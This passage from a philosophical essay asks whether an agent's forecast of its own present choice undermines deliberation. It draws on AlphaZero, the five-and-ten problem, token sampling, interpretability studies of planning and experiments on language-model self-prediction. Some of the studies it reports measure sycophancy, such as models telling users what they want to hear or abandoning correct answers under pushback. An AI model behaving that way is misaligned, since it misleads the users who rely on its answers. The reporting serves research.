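After 100 simulations the program plays A, although B has the higher value. It would have played B if it had given the moves equal probabilities. So a forecast of the present choice can change that choice without being part of any option's value. AlphaZero's probabilities therefore seem to be useful without being betting rates, although Levi held that such probabilities must be either betting rates or useless.

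Spohn's own claim is easier to defend, because he was describing decision models and not how anyone deliberates. After about 400 simulations B overtakes A, and the forecast matters less as the search continues. *Chess AI* (2021) also notes that the program relies more on Q as it makes more tries. An agent with unlimited time could do without the forecast, but a program with a few seconds for each move can't examine everything and does much better with a good one.

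The network makes its forecast before the search begins, but the program keeps using that forecast in every simulation until it moves, so the timing doesn't help the strong thesis. It would help only if each simulation counted as a separate deliberation, and no single simulation determines the move.

The network's probabilities further down the tree do affect the value of the present move, because they help determine which continuations go into its average. These probabilities are forecasts of the program's own later moves and of its opponent's replies, and Levi allows both.

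A confident forecast can also harm the search, because a move with a probability of 0 gets no bonus, however rarely the search has tried it. *AlphaZero*'s designers mixed random noise into the probabilities for the present move, so the search may look at moves that the network had nearly ruled out. *Global optimization of quantum dynamics with AlphaZero deep exploration* (2019), which applies the same method to physics, gives the noise a weight of one quarter.

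### Why an agent might take 5 dollars over 10

Predicting the present choice causes more trouble in the *five-and-ten problem*, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An agent that knows its own program can take a 5-dollar note or a 10-dollar note. The program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if the agent takes the 5 it gets *x*, and if it takes the 10 it gets *y*". If it finds a proof of such a statement with *x* greater than *y*, the agent takes the 5. Otherwise the agent takes the 10.

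One would expect it to take the 10. But let S be the statement "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". If the search is long enough, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. The agent then gets 5 dollars, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the 10. In standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
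4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's proof system can establish this by going through the first three steps.
5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that proves "if S has a proof, then S is true" also proves S.
6. So S does have a proof, and the agent takes the 5.

The agent's conclusion, "if it takes the 10 it gets 0", is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10. Levi's weak thesis would prevent this sort of problem, since the proof rules out an option that the agent is supposed to be evaluating. An agent that used probabilities would have a similar problem if it were certain that it wouldn't take the 10, because it would have to divide by 0 to calculate the expected reward for taking it.

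Under one remedy, the *chicken rule*, the agent takes any action that it can prove it won't take. Step 1 then fails, because to prove that the agent would take the 5, the proof system would have to prove that the rule won't be triggered, and therefore that the system itself is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The rule implements the weak thesis as a program, and its drawback is that the agent can't work out from its own code what it is about to do. The rule is also dangerous if the proof system is inconsistent, because the system then proves everything, including that the agent won't take its worst option, and so the agent takes it.

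Random exploration, as in Kim and Lee's version of Self-AIXI, keeps the probability of every action above 0 and lets the agent find out what the 10 is worth. An agent that picks a note at random 2 per cent of the time loses 5 cents a turn on average. But if one of the options is walking off a roof, a 1 per cent chance of doing so at every step is far too high. Catt and colleagues mention a result that agents that meet certain strict standards of optimality "die with certainty". As Meulemans and colleagues explain, dying doesn't count against their optimality, because every policy is equally good for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

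The agent could instead treat its action as an input from outside, as AIXI does, and calculate what the world would return for each input. It would then see that the 10 is worth more. This causes problems when the world contains copies of the agent or predictions of its action, since these don't change with the input. An agent using functional decision theory tries to account for them by working out what would follow if its program had a different output. Meulemans and colleagues object that nobody has yet given this supposition a precise mathematical meaning when the program has only one possible output.

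They prefer to let the agent be uncertain which universe it is in and to treat its action as evidence. This avoids the division by 0, but it can bring back the original mistake. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent confident that it is in a universe where it takes the 5 and gets 5 dollars, and gives the other 1 per cent to a universe where it takes the 10 and the note is worthless. Given that it takes the 10, it is certain that it will get nothing, so it takes the 5. It gets 5 dollars, as it expected, and never discovers its mistake about the 10. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with any deterministic policy, because some set of beliefs will make that policy look best and never be contradicted by the evidence. The weak thesis doesn't prevent this, since the agent did leave itself a 1 per cent chance of taking the 10.

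## A language model whose next choice is one token away

AlphaZero keeps separate figures for how likely it is to play a move and how good the move looks, whereas a language model has only a probability for each thing it could write next. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, its neural network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a short piece of code called the sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most probable token, as in the experiments in *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023).

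Suppose a model is continuing the sentence "With the fish she ordered a glass of" and gives "white" a probability of 0.7 and "red" 0.3. If the 0.7 is a credence about what the model is about to write, then a language model violates the strong thesis every time it writes a word.

### Forecasting other writers and setting the odds

The 0.7 starts out as a forecast of what other people write. In pretraining, developers run the network over a very large collection of existing text and adjust it to raise the probability of whichever token comes next. If 70 per cent of such sentences continue with "white", a network that gives "white" a probability of *p* has an average penalty of

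−0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

which is lowest when *p* is 0.7. At this stage the figure depends on evidence, like the guess of a waiter who has watched many diners order.

When the model writes, the sampler uses this forecast about other people as the odds for a random draw. The 0.7 now works more like the absent-minded driver's die than like a credence. It is also an accurate forecast of the model's own output if the sampler leaves the odds unchanged. Under greedy decoding, however, the model writes "white" every time. Many samplers also have a temperature setting, which sharpens or flattens the odds. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler squares each probability and rescales the results, so "white" comes up with a probability of 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84. The network outputs 0.7 in all three cases, so it is hard to read that number as a forecast of what the model will do.

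After pretraining, developers usually train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model now writes its own text, and a reward replaces the existing text as the standard. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls the model the policy, the text so far the state, and the next token the action. If "white" earns a reward of 1 and "red" earns 0, the average reward is *p*, the model's probability of choosing "white". The average is highest when *p* is 1, so training pushes *p* towards 1 even though 30 per cent of writers choose "red".

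Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the earlier probabilities. With the usual penalty, the best policy multiplies the earlier odds by *e* to the power *r*/β, where *r* is the difference in reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If *r* and β are both 1, the odds on "white" rise from 7:3 to about 6.3:1, and its probability rises from 0.7 to 0.86. The new probability combines evidence about writers with a preference for one word, so it doesn't match how often anybody orders white wine. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (2025) similarly distinguishes estimating how text is distributed from giving the correct response.

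In pretraining, the 0.7 a model assigns to a token is a forecast of what other writers would write next, and after reinforcement learning it is part of a policy. It doesn't have to be a credence about the model's own act in either case. Someone who follows Joyce might reply that the 0.7 brings about what it forecasts, as a deliberating agent's beliefs do. But the 0.7 affects the choice only through the sampler, and a different sampler setting can give the same token a different chance of being chosen.

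The Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the label "next-token predictor" confuses levels of description. At the level where the label fits an AI, it also fits people, since they predict what they will sense next. If that is right, a network's training doesn't settle whether it is predicting or choosing when it writes.

### What the network computes before it needs it

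The network's output gives probabilities for only the next token. To get a probability for the token after that, one would have to run the network on each candidate for the next token and average the results. But a network may carry information about later tokens in its hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes at each token on the way to its output.

Pal and colleagues tested this in 2023 on GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. In their example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They moved a single hidden state from the end of such a text into a run on an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model still wrote the same tokens. With a prompt trained for the purpose, they recovered the token after next more than 48 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a baseline that used only the preceding token. Accuracy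 was 95 per cent where the model was most confident and 26 per cent where it was least. But in a phrase like "New York City", the first word nearly determines the second, so a network could carry this information without preparing for later tokens.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tried to separate two ways that a network's work at one token could help it at a later one. In *pre-caching*, the network does work that is useful only for the later token. With *breadcrumbs*, work that is useful for the current token also happens to help later. They trained some models "myopically", so that training never adjusted the computation at one token to improve the prediction of a later one. GPT-2, a small model, reached a prediction error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use the hidden states of earlier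 tokens did much worse, at 5.33. So most of what GPT-2 gained from earlier states came from breadcrumbs.

Myopic training hurt performance far more in an artificial task that required computation in advance, where the myopic models did little better than a model that always answered zero. The gap between myopic and ordinary training also grew with model size, in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

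### A rhyme before the line

Rhyme is a good test because the last word of a line has to rhyme with a much earlier word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers split the model's hidden states into features, which are patterns that tend to go with one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

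When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model moved towards "habit" instead and led up to it with different words. In 25 other poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

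Later studies of open models found that this kind of planning is less common than the carrot poem suggests. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters by changing the hidden state at one token near the end of the first line, pushing it towards a different rhyme. After the change, one model wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Changing the state at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but changing it at the line break had a strong effect in only two, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

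That difference matters for what the model has planned. Changing the last word may alter only the model's record of what it has to rhyme with, and the model may then find a rhyme when it reaches the end of the next line. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared what researchers can read from a state with what the model uses. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from hidden states, and could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced the state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the last word of the first line, even though the probes had worked on them too.

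Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no plan at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a rhyme word there made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Replacing the whole state changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin presents this as a limit on how far the Claude result extends, not a refutation of it, because these models are much smaller and the tools for finding features are different.

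### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words before it so that they fit. The simplest test was the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of five Qwen3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. The two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned noun made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening those features corrected many of the failures.

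X in the three-move game chose her first move by asking how likely she was to go up at the end *if* she started. Suppose the network worked in the same way. It might give "accountant" a probability of 0.95 after "an" and 0.02 after "a", and "an" itself 0.9. The overall probability of "accountant" would then be

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.857

As with the runner's ticket, the 0.9 probability of "an" can be calculated from this figure and the two conditional ones. Under the strong thesis, the network could therefore use the 0.95 and the 0.02 while it chooses the article, but not the 0.857.

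The features Hanna and Ameisen found don't seem to be conditional in this way. They stand for "accountant" itself and raise the probability of "an". The network seems to start with the noun and fit the article to it, as someone who has decided to visit Rome then looks up trains to Rome. This makes "accountant" look more like a goal than a forecast. The noun isn't settled, though, because the sampler may still draw "a", and the model would then need another noun, perhaps "bookkeeper".

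The same models planned less over longer stretches of text. When researchers steered the larger ones towards a new rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line, the models produced that rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words in between didn't make it any more likely. Maar and colleagues found more preparation with a different test. They removed the first line and the final rhyme word, then had the model fill in the ending again. The remaining words led it to the original rhyme more often than chance. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also reports that planning weakens sharply with distance, while *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models plan further ahead in path-finding tasks than in tasks governed by grammar.

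Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training helps explain why planning is rare. In pretraining, a model that wrongly favours "a" before "accountant" incurs a small loss on that token, but then continues from the correct "an" in the training text. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistake, which may put more pressure on it to plan.

### Drafting several tokens ahead

Some systems explicitly predict a language model's next few tokens. Running a large model once for every token is slow, so engineers often add a small, fast draft model that predicts several tokens ahead. The large model then checks all of these predictions in one run. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) credits this method, called speculative decoding, to Leviathan et al. and Chen et al., who proposed it independently.

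*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the rule for checking a guess. If the draft model gave the token a probability of *d* and the large model gives it *p*, the system accepts it with probability

min(1, *p* ÷ *d*)

If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model underrated, in proportion to *p* − *d*, and discards the rest of the draft. Suppose the draft model gives "white" 0.9 and "red" 0.1, where the large model gives them 0.7 and 0.3:

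| Token | Drafted | Drafted and accepted | Added as a replacement | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.9 | 0.9 × (0.7 ÷ 0.9) = 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Red | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The system accepts 80 per cent of the drafts because the overlap between the two models' probabilities is 0.7 + 0.1. Its output has exactly the large model's probabilities, however bad the drafts are. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains that under greedy decoding, the system accepts a draft if it matches the large model's top choice. Both models rank "white" first here, so a draft model that also decodes greedily would be right every time.

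If the draft model proposes four tokens and each has an 80 per cent chance of acceptance if the earlier ones were accepted, the system accepts 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41, or about 2.4, on average. The large model adds one token of its own per run, so each run yields about 3.4 tokens instead of one. In practice the acceptance rate varies. *PARD-2* (2026) found that for Llama 3.1 8B it rises with the large model's confidence, and that an earlier draft model did worse on tokens further into the draft. The length of the text doesn't seem to lower the rate by itself. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) found no decline for drafts from independent models over 16,000 tokens of reasoning.

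Here one part of a system assigns probabilities to what another part will do milliseconds later, much as the digital assistant did for the guest at breakfast. The crowding-out thesis is consistent with this if the two parts count as separate agents. If they count as one, the system has a forecast of its own present choice and clearly benefits from it. The forecast saves time, but the acceptance rule ensures that a draft can't change the odds of any token, so the forecast doesn't become a reason for or against choosing one. AlphaZero's forecasts could change which move it played, so this is a clearer case of a forecast that is useful without being a betting rate.

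In some systems, the drafts come from a part trained for *multi-token prediction*, or predicting several tokens ahead. This part may be an extra output on the large model or a dedicated drafter, as in the system that *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) examines. With an extra output, the same network sets the odds for the next token and forecasts the ones after it. This makes it hard to treat the forecaster and the chooser as two agents, but the forecasts are about later tokens, and Levi allows an agent to predict its later choices.

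When a large model checks a draft, one choice can be later than another even though the model computes the odds for both at the same time. Suppose the draft is "white wine and". In one run, before the system has accepted any token, the large model computes its odds for the first token, for the second if the first is "white", and for the third if the first two are "white wine". If the system rejects "white", it discards the other two sets of odds. If it accepts "white", it uses the second set to settle the second token. These odds are both conditional predictions and plans, like the plan for Wednesday's umbrella in Spohn's account. The third token is a later choice only because it depends on the first two.

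### Token, line, tool call or answer

Whether a planned word is a prediction or part of a choice depends on how much text counts as one choice:

| Unit of choice | Present choice | Later choices | A word the model has already planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The next token | All tokens after it | Predicted, unless it comes next |
| Line or sentence | The whole line | The lines that follow | Chosen, if it belongs to this line |
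| Tool call | Whether to call a tool, and how | What to do with the result | Chosen, if it belongs to the call |
| Whole answer | Everything up to the end of the reply | The next reply | Chosen |

The token is the easiest unit of choice to defend. Once the sampler has drawn a token, the model can't take it back, and the next token gets a fresh computation. The same network runs each time, just as the same driver reaches both exits, but its input shows how far it has got. If each token is a choice, "rabbit" is still a later choice at the line break, so the thesis allows the model to predict it. The "rabbit" features both predict the word and help produce it. But "habit" was active at the same time, which suggests that the network had narrowed down the ending without yet fixing it.

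If the unit is the *line*, "rabbit" is part of the present choice as soon as the model starts the line. Something in the model would then have to settle the whole line at the line break, and there is little evidence that this happens even in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Lindsey and colleagues had it write the same line hundreds of times, the line could end in different ways. Most of the open models seem to reread the first line when they need a rhyme, which would mean they settle even less in advance.

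A *tool call* is a request that a model sends to another program, such as a search engine or a calculator. It is a better candidate for a single choice because it has an effect outside the text, and many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they make one. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before either model had written any reasoning, the probes could separate cases that would end in a tool call from cases that wouldn't, scoring above 90 per cent on a standard measure where 50 is chance. These early predictions matched those made at the end of the reasoning more than 80 per cent of the time.

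They also pushed the hidden states towards or away from calling a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of the decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. One user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. After the push, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

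Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the models encode the choice before they reason in text. If so, the reasoning would come after the present choice, and the call would only carry out that choice. But a person who saw the request and the list of tools could often guess whether the model would call one, and a correct guess wouldn't show that the model had already decided. The pushes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers kept applying them while the model wrote its reasoning. Where the early and late readings disagree, something seems to have changed in between. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probed another kind of decision at four points in the reasoning, found that the decision formed late.

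Treating the *whole answer* as one choice raises the same problem on a larger scale. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests whether a model's yes-or-no answer can be read from its hidden states before the reasoning starts. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) explains how such a result can mislead when the probe reads states in the middle of the reasoning. A model working through a puzzle often names wrong candidates before the right one. Han, Kim and Jeon read the states of Qwen3.5-4B just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate it was about to name 97 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent by chance. Another identified the final answer from the same states 22 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent by chance.

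A probe that finds the answer just before the model writes it may therefore have found only the next word. But when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on exam questions, they could read the final answer much more easily than the next candidate. They had changed the model, the task and the type of probe at the same time, so they can't say which made the difference.

A probe that reliably reads the final answer doesn't show that the whole reply is one choice, because a short answer such as "yes" may be fixed early while the hundreds of words around it are still open. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that the first hidden states of a chain of thought contain little information about its length. The whole reply also fails Levi's condition for an option. When the sampler draws at random, nothing at the start guarantees any particular reply. Greedy decoding makes the reply certain from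 the start, but the model may not have worked it out yet.

### Whether there is any deliberation

The thesis applies to a language model only if the model deliberates, which many people would deny. Maar and colleagues quote a sceptical argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that a system which takes constant time over each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". A person can think longer about a hard choice than an easy one, but the network runs through the same number of layers whether the next word is "the" or the answer to a difficult question. On this view, a draft model that forecasts the next token is predicting a process that involves no deliberation, so no agent is forecasting its own choice.

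The argument has some force for a single token but much less for a model that writes a chain of thought, because such a model can spend more tokens on a harder question. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped two models after each step of a maths problem and asked for the answer at once. The results suggest that the models worked towards the answer step by step and hadn't fixed it at the start. If this counts as deliberation, the reasoning tokens are steps in it, like the changes in which way the man in Damascus leans, and the present choice is the answer or tool call they lead to. The thesis would then apply to that choice until the reasoning ends, though the network could still predict each token along the way as a later choice.

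A defender of the thesis might still require more than extra computation, because Levi's objection to self-prediction was about an agent with standards for rejecting options. A pretrained network continuing a sentence about wine may estimate that "red" is a less common choice, but it has no evident standard by which "red" is a worse one. Reinforcement learning supplies something closer to a standard, since it lowers the probability of outputs that received less reward. But the developers applied that standard during training, and the network may just carry out the result. A model comes closer to what Levi had in mind when it writes down two possible answers, checks them against the question and rejects one, which takes many tokens.

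## A language model asked to forecast its own answer

Besides using probes to read a model's coming choice from its hidden states, researchers can ask the model how it would answer a given question in a separate run. The two runs use the same network but share no memory, so nothing in the first can determine what happens in the second. In the first run, the model chooses only what to report. Its answer in the second belongs to a separate deliberation, like the absent-minded driver's choice at the other exit, so the forecast is consistent with the crowding-out thesis.

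### Whether a model predicts itself better than others can

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work responds to. They recorded a model's answers to many questions, then trained it to predict features of its own answers, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model on the same records to predict the first model. If the records held everything there was to know about the first model, the second should have predicted it just as well as the first predicted itself.

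Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match. But a model's advantage in predicting itself disappeared for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, where the two models scored 74.5 and 76.5 per cent. The method also failed when the answers were long.

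A model could make such a forecast in two ways. Suppose the question is whether a user should save a bonus or spend it. The model can go by evidence, such as the fact that assistants usually recommend saving, or that it recommended saving in most of its recorded conversations. Or it can work through the question, decide in favour of saving, and report that. Binder and colleagues suggest that their models used the second method, computing the answer internally and then picking out the requested feature. This would explain the trouble with long answers, since a network can't compose a whole story before it writes the first word.

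A commenter on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a forum post about the experiment, concluded that a trained model may treat "what is the third letter of your response?" as "what is the third letter of the answer?", in which case it answers without referring to itself. Another participant replied that a model which gets this right even where other models answer differently shows at least minimal introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) take a middle position in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They accept that a model simulating its own computation uses something other models lack, but they reserve "introspection" in the strong sense for a system that represents its own states as such, which simulation doesn't require.

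This account also makes GPT-4o's low score seem less surprising. If GPT-4o partly worked through the questions itself, it arrived at its own answers, which often differ from Llama's.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a related doubt. In one experiment, models not trained to predict themselves chose between two completions of a sentence, and the researchers compared these choices with the probabilities the models gave to each completion. Similar models predict each other well, and every model is most similar to itself. After accounting for this, the researchers found no additional advantage for models predicting themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews both sets of results and concludes that models do predict themselves better than others can, because each has access to the concepts it has learned,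 but that this doesn't show awareness of their own processing.

### Telling the two ways apart

The change in behaviour is the best clue in Binder and colleagues' experiment. A model that relied on stored records would have kept predicting its old behaviour until someone gave it new records, whereas one that works through the question would report its new answer immediately.

Choices that vary from run to run offer another test. Suppose a model recommends saving in 70 per cent of runs. A forecaster who knows this from the record says "saving" every time and is right 70 per cent of the time. A forecaster who works through the choice once and reports the outcome says "saving" only 70 per cent of the time, and is right with probability

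0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

The test isn't conclusive, because a network might reach 70 per cent without using any record, by computing its odds for both answers and reporting the likelier one.

The two ways come apart more clearly when the forecast is about a tendency. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. Working through this would take a whole series of imagined conversations, so a model has to rely largely on evidence. The researchers scored the forecasts by their correlation with measured behaviour, where 1 means that the forecast rates rise and fall exactly in line with the measured ones and 0 means no relation. One of the nine evaluations measured success at a task. Averaging the other eight gives these figures for forecasts by models that could see the exact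 test questions:

| Whose behaviour the question was about | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.21 |
| Capable AI agents in general | 0.26 |
| Other models, each forecasting itself | 0.31 |

So a model's forecast of itself was no better a guide to its behaviour than its forecast of AI agents in general. Giving models a record of their own past behaviour didn't give them an advantage in predicting themselves either. A separate model that read the same record predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19 on the evaluations where the two could be compared, including the task-success evaluation. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) recommends this comparison, because a model with special access to itself should predict itself better than another model with the same outside information. The one clear effect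 of asking about "you" was on evaluations where a high rate is harmful. There, models that had only a description of the situation forecast rates for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of forecast they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their forecasts partly described how they had behaved before it. A forecaster that relies on a record should fail in this way. Binder and colleagues found the opposite for single answers. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the results differ because a rate across hundreds of situations isn't present in any one computation. When a network answers one question, the answer is present somewhere in its computation, so training can teach the network to report a feature of that answer.

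The newer studies therefore narrow the 2024 result more than they overturn it. Models seem to have some advantage in predicting their own short answers to a question they can see, although similarity between models may account for part of it. There is little sign of an advantage in predicting their broader tendencies, and recent large models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did not detectably improve on smaller ones.

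A model that can run other programs can find out its own answer more easily by asking a copy of itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly failed to estimate what they would have decided in a different situation. The researchers then let the models send a changed prompt to a fresh copy of themselves and read the reply. This combines the two ways, since the copy works through the choice and the original treats the result as evidence.

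### Prediction or early decision

A model that forecasts its answer by working through the question may seem to have simply decided early. An experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) bears on this. The researchers gave models 196 ethical dilemmas with two options each. For each dilemma, a model reasoned in writing and then gave a probability for each option, and the researchers averaged ten such runs. They also asked the model to give, without any written reasoning, both its immediate view of the dilemma and a forecast of what it would conclude after reasoning.

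The forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were much closer to its reasoned conclusions than to its immediate views. If the forecasts were only early decisions, they should have resembled the immediate views, so Naphade and colleagues infer that the model has some access to where its reasoning will lead. They also found that models without special training generally predicted themselves better than other models could predict them, though that result combines this task with three others, including one about guessing words from clues.

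The GPT-5.2 result has at least two other explanations. Asking for a forecast might help only by making the model more cautious, because the measure of distance penalises overconfidence heavily. If a model ends up at 70 per cent for one option after reasoning, an immediate view of 95 per cent gets a penalty of 0.32, while an uninformative 50 per cent gets only 0.08. Or the request might make the model decide more carefully. The researchers found that a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, spread its attention over more of the text under the forecasting prompt. They conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, which sounds more like a better decision than a prediction.

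Forecasting a choice and making it are hard to separate in a person. As Hieronymi suggested in the adoption case, a woman who forecasts her choice from her own view of the reasons may find that she has decided. Her view of her future then doesn't rest on evidence of how reliable she is. Hieronymi thinks people are entitled to move directly from their reasons to such a view unless something shows that they can't rely on themselves.

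A model forecasting a separate run has no such entitlement, because that run never receives its conclusion. The other run will start from the question again and may reach a different answer about the bonus. The model reaches its conclusion by deciding what to recommend, but when it applies that conclusion to the other run, it is making a prediction. Its decision is only evidence of what the other run will answer, and good evidence only if both runs work in the same way.

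When the forecast stays in the text and the model answers below it, the forecast becomes part of the input to that answer. If the model simply repeats the forecast, it made its decision when it wrote the forecast. But it may instead treat the forecast as one more consideration, and then whether the forecast comes true depends on how the model responds to reading it.

### When the chooser reads the forecast

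In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), the philosopher Amanda Askell proposed that nobody can predict a free agent's choices in every case, even with full information about the agent and the situation, and even if the agent never decides at random. This claim is weaker than the crowding-out thesis because it allows many accurate predictions of present choices, but stronger because it also limits what other people can predict.

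Her example is a machine that predicts people's actions with 99 per cent accuracy as long as they don't see the predictions. Bob is a rebel who does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts. If he sees that the probability of his doing something is 50 per cent or more, he doesn't do it, and if it is lower, he does. The researchers ask the machine what Bob will do after he reads its answer, and no answer it can give will be accurate.

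Askell traces the problem to three assumptions that can't all be true: that some process predicts every process accurately, that some process always defies predictions about itself, and that these two processes can be run together. She finds it hard to deny that Bob could defy a prediction someone else shows him. It is easier to deny that he could defy his own prediction, since he may be unable to avoid forming an accurate one between settling on an act and doing it. In that case, he could never defy it.

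Askell also uses Bob to qualify Joyce's claim that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy. If Bob enjoys proving predictions wrong, other people's predictions about him are good reasons for him to act. She thinks Bob's own earlier beliefs about what he will do can be good reasons too.

The same thing can happen between two runs of a language model. Suppose the first run forecasts whether the second will choose red or white wine, and a program puts the forecast into the second run's prompt. If the second run involves no randomness, it can respond in only four ways:

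| Second run | Choice after reading "red" | Choice after reading "white" | Forecast that comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses red | Red | Red | "Red" |
| Always chooses white | White | White | "White" |
| Follows the forecast | Red | White | Either |
| Defies the forecast | White | Red | Neither |

A forecast can therefore be accurate after the chooser has read it if at least one of the possible forecasts leads to the choice it names. If the second run follows whatever it reads, either forecast will be accurate, and the first run in effect makes the choice. An accurate announcement is impossible only when the second run defies whatever it reads. Even then, an observer who keeps quiet can make two correct conditional predictions, that the run will choose white if it reads "red" and red if it reads "white". *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009)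 makes a similar distinction for a whole universe. If its laws fix everything that happens, an observer outside the universe could in principle predict all of it, but a predictor inside may not be able to.

A chooser that responds by degrees is easier to predict. Suppose that a forecast of *x* for red makes the second run choose red with probability 0.9 − 0.5*x*. A forecast of 0.9 lowers the chance to 0.45, and a forecast of 0.2 raises it to 0.8, so both are wrong. The accurate forecast satisfies

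*x* = 0.9 − 0.5*x*

which gives *x* = 0.6. The second run dislikes being predictable and still does exactly what the forecast said. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, describes how the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, established the general result in 1954. Some announced forecast will be correct if people's response to it is bounded and has no sudden jumps. Bob's response jumps from certainly acting to certainly not acting at 50 per cent, so it never meets the forecast. The result also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the right figure. As Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster has to know how people will respond, including how far they will believe the forecast.

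Hiding the forecast may not be enough if the agent can work it out. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that an agent who knows as much as the predictor could repeat the predictor's calculation, do the opposite, and so be unpredictable in principle. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied in 1966 that the two may not both be able to finish their calculations, because the predictor has to calculate what the agent will calculate, which includes the predictor's own calculation. A predictor with enough computing power might predict any given agent, and an agent with enough might escape any given predictor, but it doesn't follow that both could have enough against each other. The predictor can't succeed by reversing its forecast at the last moment either, because the agent will defy whichever forecast is final. An agent that tried to predict itself by simulating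 everything it was about to do, and then defy the result, would have to simulate its own simulation, and it seems it would never finish.

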